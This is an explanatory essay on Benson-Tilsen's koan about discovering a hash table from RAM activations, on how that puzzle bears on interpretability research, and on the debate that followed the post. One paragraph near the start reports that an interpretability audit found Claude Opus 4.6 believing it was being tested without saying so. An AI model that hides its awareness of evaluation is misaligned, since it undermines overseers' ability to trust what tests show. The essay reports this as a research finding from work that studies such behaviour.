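# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations"

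## The puzzle of a hash table seen only through computer memory

"Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations" is a dialogue that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published in April 2024 on his blog and on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. A koan is a puzzle that a Zen teacher sets a student. In Benson-Tilsen's koan, you find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. You can watch the charges in its memory switch on and off in patterns that clearly have some order, but you don't know what any of them mean. The puzzle is how you would come to understand what the machine is doing.

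Benson-Tilsen cares about the puzzle because he sees the same difficulty in the study of minds. Recordings of a brain or an AI system may reflect everything that happens inside it and still be a poor source of the concepts needed to understand it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came to the puzzle from logic and mathematics. According to an undated Foresight Institute profile, he worked on the foundations of rational agency, roughly the theory of what it takes to reason and decide well. He collaborated on "Logical Induction", a paper about how a reasoner can give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. In June 2017, after that collaboration, he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

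Two characters, Red and Blue, hold the conversation. Red argues Benson-Tilsen's side, while Blue objects, proposes ideas and occasionally jokes. The dialogue draws on a real exchange in which Joss Oliver of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried a version of the koan. Benson-Tilsen credits Oliver with many of Blue's ideas.

### Memory, data structures and neural networks

A computer's working memory, or RAM, is a large array of cells, each either charged (1) or uncharged (0). The processor reads the cells in groups, and each group has a numbered address. Eight cells in the pattern 00001100 stand for the number 12 if the program treats them as a number. The same pattern could be a shade of grey in a picture or part of an instruction, and the cells alone don't show which.

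A data structure is a way of arranging data in memory so that the operations a program needs most are fast. An alphabetical list, for example, is quick to search but slow to add to, because every entry after the new one has to move.

The koan closely resembles a problem in AI research. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of internal settings, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Engineers design the training but do not choose what the network learns. While the network runs, its internal units take changing values called activations, much as memory cells switch in a running computer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an analysis mechanistic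 only if researchers both examine the network's internals and intervene on them, for instance by disabling a component, to establish what causes what.

By late 2026 this research has practical uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates activations into readable text. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, Barez and colleagues judge that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long had full understanding as its main aim, has moved towards nearer-term safety work such as tracing the causes of misbehaviour.

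### A hash table with four keys

The koan centres on the hash table, a data structure that lets a program find one item among many with very little searching. Each item has a key, such as a customer number. The program applies a fixed calculation, the hash function, to the key to get the number of the slot where the item belongs. To find the item again, the program repeats the calculation and looks in that slot.

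Take the keys 12, 20, 31 and 44, and a table with eight slots numbered 0 to 7. Let the hash function be

slot = (s × key mod 101) mod 8

where "mod" means "take the remainder after dividing by", and s is a seed, a number that the program picks when it starts. If s is 1, the first two steps change nothing, because all four keys are smaller than 101. What remains is to divide by 8 and keep the remainder. Key 12 gives slot 4, key 20 gives slot 4, key 31 gives slot 7, and key 44 gives slot 4 again.

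Three keys now map to the same slot, which programmers call a collision. One of the simplest ways to handle a collision is to put the later key in the next free slot, going back to slot 0 after the last one. If the keys are inserted in the order given, 12 goes in slot 4, 20 goes in slot 5, and 44 goes in slot 6 because slots 4 and 5 are full. A later search for 44 follows the same path, checking slot 4, which holds 12, then slot 5, which holds 20, and then slot 6. A search for 9 checks only slot 1, the slot given by the arithmetic. That slot is empty, so 9 is not in the table.

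A hash table isn't necessary for four keys. But finding one key among a million in an unsorted list takes about half a million comparisons on average, while finding it in a hash table of suitable size takes only a few, however many items the table holds.

If the program restarts with s = 7, key 12 becomes 84, which leaves 4 on division by 8, so the key goes to slot 4. Key 20 becomes 140, which leaves 39 on division by 101 and then 7 on division by 8, so it goes to slot 7. In the same way, key 31 goes to slot 7 and key 44 to slot 5. The table below adds a third case, with the original seed and sixteen slots instead of eight.

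| Setting | Slots computed for 12, 20, 31, 44 | Slots where they end up |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1, 8 slots | 4, 4, 7, 4 | 4, 5, 7, 6 |
| Seed 7, 8 slots | 4, 7, 7, 5 | 4, 7, 0, 5 |
| Seed 1, 16 slots | 12, 4, 15, 12 | 12, 4, 15, 13 |

The data are the same in every row, and a program that looks up key 31 in the table gets the same answer each time, but somebody watching the RAM sees three different patterns.

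These changes are common in ordinary computing. The programming language Python, by default, picks a new seed for text keys every time a program starts. Table size can change while a program is running. Crowded tables have more collisions, so hash table programs usually move everything into a larger table once the old one is between 60 and 75 per cent full. Two more keys would bring the eight-slot table to 75 per cent. The observer would then see a burst of activity in which every key moves to a new place, although the items themselves are unchanged.

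The table's position in memory varies too. If the table starts at address 4000 and each slot takes up eight addresses, slot 4 is at 4032. On the next run the table may start at 9200, which puts slot 4 at 9232. The layout also depends on the order in which the keys are added. With seed 1, adding the four keys in reverse order puts 44 in slot 4 and 12 in slot 6.

All these runs share a rule that connects keys to places in memory. Someone who knows about hash tables can look for that rule, but without that knowledge they would have no reason to suspect that there are keys.

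### From brains to hash tables

The dialogue opens with Red's claim that our own thinking, beginning with the language we think in, is the only source of real data about how minds work. Blue doubts this, because neuroscientists can observe neurons firing, blood flow, and the brain's anatomy and chemistry, and can compare all of it with behaviour. To Blue, these observations seem to be data about minds too.

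Red falls back on the narrower claim that neuroscience is not a good way to gain the concepts we lack. The rest of the koan depends on this claim. Ordinary brain research, which proceeds by forming and testing hypotheses, would produce those concepts in the very long run, but mostly as a side effect. Red compares this to learning quantum mechanics by studying soccer. Anyone who insisted on predicting a match with extreme accuracy would eventually have to learn quantum mechanics, but there are much faster ways to learn it.

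A closer comparison is a physicist who simulates a pocket calculator in enough detail to predict what the display will show after any sequence of button presses. The physicist could do this without ever seeing that the device adds. Addition explains the calculator's design, but only someone who asks about the design will be led to it. Red concedes that writing the simulator would itself take some addition, which weakens the example a little. The example still shows that prediction differs from understanding, and it shows this clearly because we already have the concept of addition and can name what the physicist has missed. If Red is right, nobody can yet do that with minds.

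Blue replies, as many scientists would, that the brain is complicated, so researchers should begin with simple, concrete questions that the available data can answer, work out the low-level algorithms, and build up from there. Red answers that an observation that is excellent for checking an idea may be of little use for finding it. For example, Mercury's orbit departs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explains the discrepancy, which helps convince doubters, but that doesn't mean that studying Mercury's orbit is a good way to arrive at general relativity. Red accepts that neuroscience is worthwhile when the researcher has good taste and keeps the larger question in mind.

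Red then asks Blue to imagine learning how operating systems work, the software that lets many programs share one machine. Blue has a computer to study, but can't use its screen, keyboard, files, code or hard drive. Blue gets only noisy, intermittent access to a random and changing selection of locations in RAM. Blue would have to work out, among other things, how one processor runs several programs by turns and how the system gives each program access to the right parts of memory. Red thinks this would be really, really hard to do by staring at the memory cells.

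To bring the story closer to mechanistic interpretability, Red offers access to all of the RAM and the processor. Benson-Tilsen mentions that field only in passing here, as his subject is how to understand minds in general, but the offer still improves the argument. Patchy, noisy access would make almost anything hard to learn, so a sceptic could blame the missing data. Full access removes that explanation, and Red has to argue that the investigator lacks the right concepts.

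Operating systems are large, so Red narrows the problem. The computer is secretly running a program that uses a hash table, and the investigator, who does not know what a hash table is, can see only the RAM. The task is to find a way of investigating that leads reasonably efficiently to an understanding of hash tables. Efficiency matters because Red never argues that the slow route is impossible. The RAM may contain all the information needed. An ordinary computer keeps a running program's instructions there too, so a complete recording would include the hashing arithmetic in coded form, but the investigator would lack the concepts to recognize it.

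Blue suggests looking for correlations between activations and using them to infer which hidden variables cause which. Red calls this a solid idea for many situations but a bad fit for this one. For example, with the four keys and seed 1, an observer could correctly record that slot 6 fills only after slots 4 and 5, but that observation becomes useless as soon as the program restarts with seed 7.

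Red contrasts this with Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist who experimented with magnets and electric currents. The simple equations of electromagnetism were also hidden from Faraday, in a sense, but much less deeply. He could handle the phenomenon directly and examine it until he knew it well, whereas RAM gives a garbled and partial picture of a hash table. Red grants that an expert in hashing might sometimes recover what the program is doing, but the koan is about acquiring the concept, which such an expert already has.

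The contrast does not separate two advantages Faraday had. His materials were close to the phenomenon, and he could change a current and observe the effect, whereas the investigator in the hash-table puzzle only watches. Interpretability researchers do intervene under the definition Barez and colleagues use, so in that respect they are better placed than someone reading RAM.

### Green's problem

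Blue next suggests going through the ideas one already has to see whether any of them explains the data. Red stipulates that the investigator knows nothing helpfully close to a hash table. This is awkward for Blue, who knows what a hash table is, and for any reader who does too. So Red introduces a friend, Green, who has never met hash tables or anything much like them and who faces a computer running a mystery algorithm. The question is then what advice would make Green more likely to work out how hash tables work.

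Blue says Green could simulate various algorithms and compare their output with the RAM, or talk to other people and hope that one of them knows about hash tables. Red agrees that talking to people would work for Green but rules it out because it would not work for us. Red thinks that nobody clearly understands the core structure of minds and that no page on the internet explains it clearly. Advice to Green may therefore draw only on the kind of resources that we have too.

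Red illustrates that restriction with a parallel case that gives Blue the same problem as Green. An alien computer is running a program that uses a data structure unlike any humans know, though a human could understand it. Blue can view the RAM and has to understand what the computer is doing, but can't look up the answer or ask a better-informed friend.

Blue then suggests looking for correlations between the RAM and the current in wires going in or out, or comparing the recordings with those of processes one understands. Blue complains that this all just seems like science, and that it is hard to see what else could help. Red finds the word "science" too vague to be useful. Science as a social practice deals mainly with making results clear to others and verifying them, and offers much less guidance on coming up with hypotheses, which is what Green needs help with.

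A good answer has to redirect Green's search enough to speed it up substantially, without giving the concept away. It also has to apply to the alien computer and to our own ignorance about minds. Explaining hash tables to Green would end the search at once, but it is cheating, and nobody can explain minds to us that way. "Try harder" applies to all these cases but hardly helps. The advice Red has in mind, to go and program a computer to do something useful, lies between the two.

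## The proposed answer and the argument for it

Red starts by sorting Blue's earlier suggestions. Looking for correlations, explaining part of the recording and simulating algorithms to compare with the RAM are all ways of getting the idea from the data. Green could also get the idea from ideas Green already has. Red compares this to writing random programs in Python after loading a library of ready-made functions. In theory the random programs would eventually include everything even without the library, but in practice the library affects what turns up soon. A cruder method is to try every combination of existing ideas. Red thinks even that nearly trivial advice could help, because we might find Green stuck and not trying anything.

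Other people's ideas are another possible source, but Red has already ruled them out. Blue suggests performance-enhancing drugs, and Red imagines Green thinking for 20 per cent more hours a week and still getting nowhere. Red then points out that mathematicians make progress without taking measurements or copying anyone. Blue attributes this partly to practice on easier problems. Red likes this answer because Green could practise on other phenomena that require new concepts and can be observed only in garbled form.

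Red mainly objects to tying every new idea closely to the data. Red divides a search into producing ideas ("babble") and discarding them ("prune"). An investigator who keeps an idea only if it soon improves predictions of the RAM is pruning very hard. In the example with four keys, suppose Green thinks that each item determines its own place in memory. This is the central idea of hashing, but by itself it predicts nothing. To predict where key 31 will go, Green also needs the seed, the division by 101, the number of slots and the table's address. With the wrong address or seed, Green's predictions are little better than guesses.

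The rule that a memory cell will probably keep its present value immediately improves Green's predictions. So does the observation that slot 6 fills after slots 4 and 5, at least until the program restarts. Green keeps both and drops the thought about places. Red accepts that demanding quick gains narrows the search and is related to the goal, but this demand also moves the better ideas much further down the list of things Green will try.

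### The J-trees hint

Blue remarks that mathematicians often solve a hard problem with theory from another area, but can't see how to do the same with a single alien computer. Red stipulates that there are no others, and doubts that other alien objects would help much. The nearest things to a hash table that Red can think of outside computing don't really explain one. An alphabetical index has the quick lookup, and drawing lots to put objects into groups has the even spread.

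Red then tells Blue, as a hint, that Blue never works out what the alien computer is running, but that in the year 3000 the algorithm will be called "J-trees". Blue thinks this is useless, then notices that "J-trees" is a human name, so humans must know the algorithm by then. Red confirms that nobody else learned it from the alien computer, so somebody must have invented it separately. Blue proposes to fly kites until that happens. Red concedes that this would technically work, but it wouldn't speed anything up.

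They then ask why anyone would invent J-trees. Presumably J-trees are useful or interesting, and if nothing outside computing uses them, people must have reached them by working with computers. Blue suggests that they are natural abstractions, concepts that different investigators working in the same domain tend to arrive at independently. Red agrees "to some extent". Blue can now give Green the same advice, to work with computers.

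Such advice can be more or less specific. "Do hard things" applies to everyone and barely helps. At the other extreme, Blue suggests a slow calculation on a long list with many duplicates, where it helps to check whether the program has already handled an item. That nearly gives away the hash table. Between the two, Red would tell Green to program a computer to be very useful for something substantial, such as a large business or a scientific investigation. Red thinks the first narrowing of the search matters most, because making a hundred-year search ten times faster saves ninety years, while another tenfold speedup saves only nine more. But the task should also leave Green free to explore, and a demanding job does so because Green has to use initiative to get it done.

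Red's limits on the advice come from an older thought experiment, *Archimedes's Chronophone*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2007. In it, you can telephone Archimedes, but the line transmits your way of thinking instead of your words. If you tell him what your culture believes about the Earth and the Sun, he hears what his own culture believes, that the Sun circles the Earth. An argument you built backwards from a conclusion you already held won't get through either. The list of duplicates fails this test because Blue used knowledge of hash tables to choose it. "Program a computer" does better, since Green can already see that the machine is a computer.

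Hash tables did come from practical work of this kind. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Hans Peter Luhn and the Birth of the Hashing Algorithm*, Luhn, an IBM engineer who had worked on machines for searching chemical records, proposed in early 1953 to speed up searches by putting entries into numbered buckets. For the telephone number 314-159-2652, his method adds the digits in pairs and keeps the last digit of each sum, which gives bucket 45487. Soon afterwards, another IBM group needed a quick way to look up names in an assembler, a program that turns written instructions into machine code. One member, Arthur Samuel, credited his colleague Gene Amdahl with the idea of putting an item in the next free slot when its own slot was taken, as Alan Konheim recounts in *Hash Functions*, a chapter of his 2010 book on hashing. The Soviet programmer Andrey Ershov had the same idea independently. This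 history fits Red's account well, but Benson-Tilsen chose an example that people had already invented, so there was bound to be a history of people inventing it.

Blue then finds a gap in the advice. Green might use gradient descent, the step-by-step automatic adjustment that trains neural networks, to get a program that does the job. The program might even contain a hash table without Green knowing anything about it. Red calls this a good point and adds the condition that Green has to be trying to understand programming, with enough taste to notice when a concept isn't satisfactory. This is a large concession, because AI developers, who have made computers extremely useful by automatic search, are in exactly the position Blue describes.

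### Three morals and the theory of a program

Red first concludes that the kind of data matters. Someone who can read and change an operating system's code is far better placed to understand the system than someone who watches its memory cells change, even if the memory data is complete. Similarly, any difference between two thoughts comes with some difference in the neurons, but Red would study a mind through the distinctions the mind makes for its own use. Red says that interpreting a mind means trying to get "the theory of the program".

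The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programmers' work is the understanding in their heads, which he called a theory. He considered code and documents secondary. Someone has a theory if they can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of the program deals with and why the piece is as it is, and can see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought that no document could fully convey such a theory.

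His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group A wrote a good one, and group B set out to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. B had the annotated code, long design notes and personal advice from A. Even so, in several major cases B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. The structure already had facilities for the job, and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of A spotted the mistakes instantly. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it entirely ineffective.

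Group B had far better material than a memory recording and still missed the design, which helps Red. But its members knew what a compiler was and lacked only one team's design, so the case is weaker evidence about how people acquire a wholly new concept. Naur also drew it from experience he had or heard about at first hand, without any controlled comparison.

Naur's view creates a difficulty for Red too. He held that nobody can recover a program's theory from its documentation alone, and that newcomers need to work closely with people who already have that theory. If the original team has gone, he would throw the code away and let a new team solve the problem afresh, which is close to Red's advice to Green. But he warned that newcomers who build a theory to fit old code will most likely end up with a different one from the original. Green, working without the aliens' code, could become an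 excellent programmer and still misunderstand their program.

Red's second moral is that apparent boundaries are mostly not boundaries. Red thinks that your thought about a stream isn't confined to your neurons, and that an investigator can reach it without going through them, because understanding is largely mathematical and anyone can do mathematics anywhere. If you see a calculator, then go away and learn addition for some other purpose, you will come to understand much of what happens inside the calculator. But you couldn't tell from addition alone whether the calculator works in binary, or what it does with a number too long for its display.

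The third moral is that understanding involves more than prediction, as in the example of the simulated calculator. Red suggests also testing whether the investigator can rebuild a hash table without the recordings, use the idea to design a different data structure, recognise a hash table that looks unlike the first one, or explain the idea in a few paragraphs so that someone else can make the predictions. In the example with four keys, a person who understands the table can work out where everything will go when it grows to sixteen slots. A model fitted only to recordings of the eight-slot table would probably get this wrong.

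### From computers to minds

Blue still asks how "program a computer" applies to minds. Red's answer is to think well, observe that thinking, and investigate and redesign it. Red wants to find principles that explain the most impressive things people do, including changing how they think. The principles should also explain what determines our values, and how we keep caring about things when our basic picture of the world changes. For example, a person can learn that a friend consists of atoms and care about the friend as much as before. The principles should hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) too, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

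To Blue this sounds like mindfulness. Red replies that it is an investigation and involves a lot of intervention. Much about human minds hardly varies, so people rarely notice it or think to give it credit or blame. Red compares this to car parts, which make more sense after you replace them with different ones.

Red accepts the word "introspection", more or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, and says that no simple characterization is widely accepted. Red is unimpressed by most earlier attempts. Red says that phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view, had little success in the past century and didn't seem to have a scientific attitude, that Buddhism dismantles the motivation for this kind of inquiry, and that psychologists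 "chickened out" because introspection isn't objective. Red gives each of these traditions about a sentence, which is too little to show that any of them failed for the reason given. Red names the linguist George Lakoff, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Yudkowsky as people who have done something like what Red wants.

The one worked example is the claim, made by philosophers, that space is necessarily infinite. Red finds this claim useful as a record of how people think, though it is worthless as physics, because the universe could be finite and curve back on itself, so that a rocket flying straight ahead would eventually return to Earth from the other side. Even when we imagine such a universe, we tend to picture it hanging in a larger, infinite space. Red suggests, without insisting, that our sense of space may come from extending our experience of nearby places without limit,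 much as we go from counting to the idea of all the numbers. The example shows how a thought can serve as data, but it contains little of the intervention that was supposed to set Red's method apart.

### The argument in five premises

Red never lays the argument out in steps. It can take this form:

1. To understand minds, people need concepts that they lack and can't easily assemble from the ones they have.
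2. Trying to predict low-level recordings is a slow way to get such concepts, even when the recordings are complete.
3. People who do demanding work in a domain tend to reach its main concepts without studying any particular specimen.
4. For minds, the demanding work is thinking, as long as the thinker also observes and changes it.
5. What people learn in this way about human thinking applies to other minds, including AI systems.

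If all five are true, researchers who want new concepts of mind should spend much more of their effort on their own thinking and less on recordings.

The hash table example is enough to refute the idea that complete data make the right concepts easy to find, because a recording could contain all the information and an intelligent observer still wouldn't know what to look for. But Red's conclusion is about which route is faster, and the dialogue includes no measurements of either. Benson-Tilsen imagined both the observer who gets stuck and the programmer who succeeds, and he can't learn from imagining them how long either would take, or how closely a neural network resembles a hash table in RAM.

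**Missing concepts.** Benson-Tilsen had argued for the first premise in his 2023 post *A hermeneutic net for agency*. One of his examples is corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it because it regards itself as flawed. The ordinary description is appealing but relies on vague notions such as "error". The usual formal tool, a utility function that scores possible states of the world, captures only some of what people want from the idea. This is good evidence that the present concepts are inadequate, but weaker evidence that better ones can't be reached from existing ideas. The post proposes to rework many existing concepts together. In the koan, Green isn't allowed any concept close to a hash table, whereas we have many rough concepts of mind.

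**Slow recordings.** The second premise looks much weaker if the investigator can run experiments. Suppose Green can choose the keys, hold the seed at 1 and start with an empty eight-slot table each time. Keys 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 then go to slots 4, 5, 6, 7 and 0, and Green could see the pattern in minutes. Adding 20 after 12 would show what happens in a collision. Interpretability researchers have even more control, because they can choose a network's inputs, edit its weights and retrain it on different data. Red admits that the ban on using the alien computer normally is artificial, and that anyone who could use its keyboard and screen should do so.

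So the difficulty only partly carries over. Green has to think of trying keys one at a time, and nobody tells an interpretability researcher what the "keys" of a network are. Controlling training is also different from writing a program, as Blue points out in the objection about gradient descent. Plain recordings can still be useful. In *Digging For Data Structures*, Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues built a system that finds data structures in a program's memory without labelled examples, but they already knew what data structures were and designed the search around them.

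Benson-Tilsen has not abandoned this position. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, posted under the name tsvibt in November 2025, he suggested that any indirect access to minds "carries very heavy costs", and extended this to neural networks. He offered the claim as an example of a bold generalization worth trying out, and said the post gave no evidence or justification.

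**Working in the domain.** The third premise holds only for natural abstractions, or something close to them. Red builds this into the hint by stipulating that people will invent J-trees. If the structure suited only the aliens' hardware or habits, Green could program for years and never come across it. Green might also never need a concept that is very useful. A search tree, which keeps items in order, can find one key among a million in about twenty comparisons, so Green might serve a large business without hashing anything. Programming experience also would not reveal details like the number 101 or today's seed, which somebody has to find by examining the machine. If an AI system is dangerous because of some quirk of its training, such details may matter most.

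**Thinking as the right kind of work.** The closest counterpart to programming a computer would be building a mind, but Red recommends studying one's own, which seems to give less access. A programmer can read every line, and a mistake often makes the program crash or run slowly, whereas someone who misdescribes their own thinking may never find out. Introspection could turn out to resemble using an operating system through its screen, which millions of people do every day without learning how processor time is divided among programs. Naur remarked, in a different context, that nobody can state the criteria we use to see similarities between faces. Intervention helps, because a person can change how they work on problems and see whether they solve more of them. But such a test could show that a change works without showing why. Blue found the same gap between success and understanding in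 Green's task.

**From human minds to AI.** *Natural Latents* (2025) offers some support for the last premise. It gives conditions under which, when two reasoners model the same environment, one's concepts are guaranteed to translate into the other's, even if the conditions hold only approximately. It also points to ample evidence that the internal concepts of humans and AI systems converge. However, these results are about concepts of the world, such as "tree". Red's argument requires humans and AI systems to share ways of thinking, and two minds could agree completely about trees but make plans or hold values in very different ways. Introspection may also vary. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, propose studying the forms it could take in natural or artificial minds, with the human form as only one of them.

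Benson-Tilsen leaves room for doubt here too. His 2025 advice applies to neural networks "even assuming those are mind-like enough", and he suggests that a chess-playing AI is too simple to reveal much about minds. If a particular network is also too simple, studying human thought won't explain it, so anyone who needs to know what it is doing will have to examine it directly.

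## Replies from researchers and the author's answers

One commenter on the post asked how anyone could be sure that the object was a computer, or that it was working properly. Benson-Tilsen replied that nobody needs certainty, and that a screen with a useful interface would be convincing enough in practice. The commenter also suggested that the puzzle might be about as hard as a scientific problem can get, because hash functions are designed to make it very hard to work out the input from the output. If that were the source of the difficulty, we would learn little from the koan about brains or neural networks, which nobody designed to be hard to decipher.

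Benson-Tilsen answered that someone who knows what to look for should still find clues in the memory, because they would see collisions and the table growing. He added that he could have chosen an algorithm without a deliberately obscure part. The example with four keys supports him. Thirteen of the 101 keys from 0 to 100 go to slot 4, so the slot number alone doesn't reveal which key the program stored. But the program also writes the key into the slot, where an observer who knows about keys can read it. A simpler hash function wouldn't help Green, whose problem is not knowing that there are keys.

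The commenter then proposed starting from the screen by triggering a simple operation, looking for the memory activity that goes with it, and working outwards from there. Benson-Tilsen called this interesting but a bad strategy. He compared it to psychophysics, which measures how sensations depend on physical stimuli, and to studying how people parse sentences. He thinks both are useful, but neither is a good way to understand the core of how minds work.

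Benson-Tilsen's objection to the commenter's plan is a little surprising, since Red says in the koan that anyone who could use the keyboard and screen should do so. Presumably Red would use them to learn what the operating system does, whereas the commenter would use them to label memory cells. The commenter's plan could work well for a hash table, because adding one key at a time exposes the pattern quickly. The objection therefore depends on minds being harder to decipher this way than hash tables, which Benson-Tilsen asserts here without argument.

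### The dispute about legible phenomena

Another commenter, who works on theoretical neuroscience, asked what was wrong with studying how people parse sentences. They had read a fair amount of linguistics and found it a good source of ideas about much more than language. Benson-Tilsen explained that by "not a good way" he meant that studying parsing would not be among the top items in a portfolio of research meant to understand minds within 30 years, though it might well be among them in a 300-year portfolio.

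Benson-Tilsen calls the usual approach streetlighting, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. It means studying what is easy to observe instead of what one needs to know. He grants that it is a very good way to make scientific progress, and maybe the only way known to work, but he thinks it is too slow.

He added that he is suspicious of "legible" phenomena in general, by which he means ones that relate easily to many familiar things. If the core of something is alien to you, whatever you can easily read is probably some distance from that core and comes with a lot of irrelevant structure. His example is bytecode, the simple instructions Python translates a program into before running it. If a program adds tax to a price, the bytecode fetches the two numbers, adds them and stores the result. Reading it teaches you something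 about how Python handles numbers in general but hardly anything about tax. Similarly, he expects the rules for combining sounds in a language to reflect ears and mouths much more than ideas.

The neuroscience commenter agreed that it is much easier to explain facts with a known theory than to find the theory from the facts. Any competent scientist who knows about evolution can explain the beaks of Darwin's finches, but it took Darwin to infer evolution from them. The commenter spent a day reading about schizophrenia in 2021 and got nowhere. In 2022, with a better theory of the brain, the commenter spent another day on it, made sense of the condition and improved the theory too. The same thing happened again in 2023.

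So a fact that is useless at one stage can become valuable at the next. The commenter applied this to Red's example of Mercury, whose orbit would not have helped Einstein in 1907, when he was struck by how much gravity resembles acceleration, but presumably helped a few years later, when he had a draft theory to work on. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso did use an unfinished version of general relativity to calculate the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. They got 18 seconds of arc per century, when the observed figure was about 43, and Einstein later gave this mismatch as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. Red mentions Mercury only as a way to explain the anomaly and convince others, which leaves out its use while the theory was still a draft.

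The commenter saw no reason why legible facts should be worse than others. "If I feel cold, I might go upstairs and put on a sweater" is legible, they argued, and anyone starting on a theory of motivation needs such examples. Benson-Tilsen agreed that a theorist should have the example in mind, but thought they would soon notice that the forces that really move the world are things like religious belief, curiosity, companies, mathematics and resentment, which theories built on examples like the sweater don't describe very well. He also pointed out that people choose facts because they are legible, which makes the facts less likely to be close to the core. Theorizing also includes the separate job of constructing new ideas, and no amount of reading the data is guaranteed to do that.

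By the end, the commenter and Benson-Tilsen held similar views. The commenter argued that naturalists before Darwin had no good theory but still made his job easier, because they gave him concepts such as "species" and "life cycle" in place of a mass of observations about individual birds. For example, Darwin did not see the significance of the finches while he was on the Galápagos. After he returned, the ornithologist John Gould told him that they were a group of closely related species.

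Benson-Tilsen saw no reason to ignore such work completely. But he would like researchers who now spend 0 to 2 per cent of their effort on questioning basic assumptions and introspective theorizing to raise that to 50 or 80 per cent. He admitted that this looks like throwing out everything else, or at least half of it. Neither he nor the commenter estimated what each kind of work yields.

### Physics as the alien computer

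Dmitry Vaintrob, who writes on interpretability and theoretical machine learning, called the koan a great piece but said he agreed with it "only about 50%". He is interested in whether researchers can understand an AI's internal thinking well enough to notice and prevent deception. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he replies with a parable in which the alien computer is physics. Time, space, waves and particles turned out to be very different from what people had expected, but physicists still worked this out. Vaintrob thinks they did it mostly by adjusting old models, gathering data and looking for things that didn't make sense, and that deep insight mattered less than outsiders imagine.

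His main example is the beginning of quantum mechanics. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists developed what they later called the old quantum theory, which they agreed made no sense but which often gave the right numbers. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, the electron can have only the energies −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electron that falls from level 3 to level 2 releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.9 electronvolts, which matches the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Nobody could explain why the electron was limited to those levels, and the method failed for helium, which has one more electron.

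In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up on orbits and calculated with tables of numbers, in which each entry belongs to a pair of energy levels, such as 3 and 2. These tables were matrices, and they led to a single theory that explained much of what the old theory had patched together. Vaintrob concludes that sloppy stopgap ideas are often useful, and that the order of discovery matters surprisingly little. People can start with waves or particles, with relativity or quantum mechanics, and they will reach the same theory if they keep testing and calculating.

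Commenters gave reasons why physics might be a special case. One argued that physicists have practically unlimited data and can easily check a theory, so they can recover from almost any starting point. Vaintrob replied that machine learning has even more of both advantages, but conceded that the goals of understanding a neural network are more complicated and that elegant mathematics helps less. His reply is convincing for questions about what a network computes, because a researcher can change a component and see what happens, but less so for the concepts Benson-Tilsen wants, since no measurement can show that you have found the right concept of a value or a goal.

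Another commenter thought that physics is easy because it is compositional, meaning that if you understand the parts, you can work out the whole. In biology this often fails. Scientists understand single neurons fairly well but groups of neurons much less well. If neural networks are like brains in this way, understanding small pieces of them may not lead to understanding the whole. Vaintrob believes that certain areas of physics suit the complexity of neural networks, and that interpretability is in some ways already past its "old quantum theory" stage, but he left his arguments for both claims to later posts.

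The example from physics can also support Red. Vaintrob, who calls his account somewhat cartoonish, credits Heisenberg and Arnold Sommerfeld with the matrices. Historians usually credit Max Born with recognising that Heisenberg's tables followed the rules of matrix multiplication. Heisenberg had not known about matrices, but Born remembered them from his student days. Mathematicians had developed them in the nineteenth century. So one of the concepts came from people who were not studying atoms, much as Red would predict, while physicists learned from the spectral data where to use it.

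Most historical arguments in this dispute can show that a route to new concepts is possible, but not that it is quicker than another. Vaintrob's case is enough to refute anyone who thinks that patient modelling never leads to strange new concepts. However, nobody can rerun the years from 1900 to 1925 with more introspection and fewer measurements to see which is quicker. The famous cases are also the successful ones, and historians rarely write about people who studied data, or their own thoughts, and found nothing.

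The commenter who asked about the computer had made a similar argument against Benson-Tilsen's conjecture that reflecting on our sense of space is the fastest way to take the first steps towards the modern mathematics of space. If that were true, the commenter said, Euler would not have had to invent topology in the eighteenth century, presumably because philosophers had by then been reflecting on space for two thousand years. Benson-Tilsen replied that he didn't follow the logic. The delay counts a little against his conjecture, but those philosophers may not have been doing the kind of investigation he has in mind.

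### A prediction about interpretability

Benson-Tilsen applied the koan to interpretability most directly in a discussion of the kinds of people AI safety needs. MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety research, had published *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), based on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and other leading figures in the field. The post used "technical AI safety" to mean research that mainly studies the current kind of AI. Benson-Tilsen wanted much more money for talented newcomers who would work independently on the central difficulties, even at the expense of existing research.

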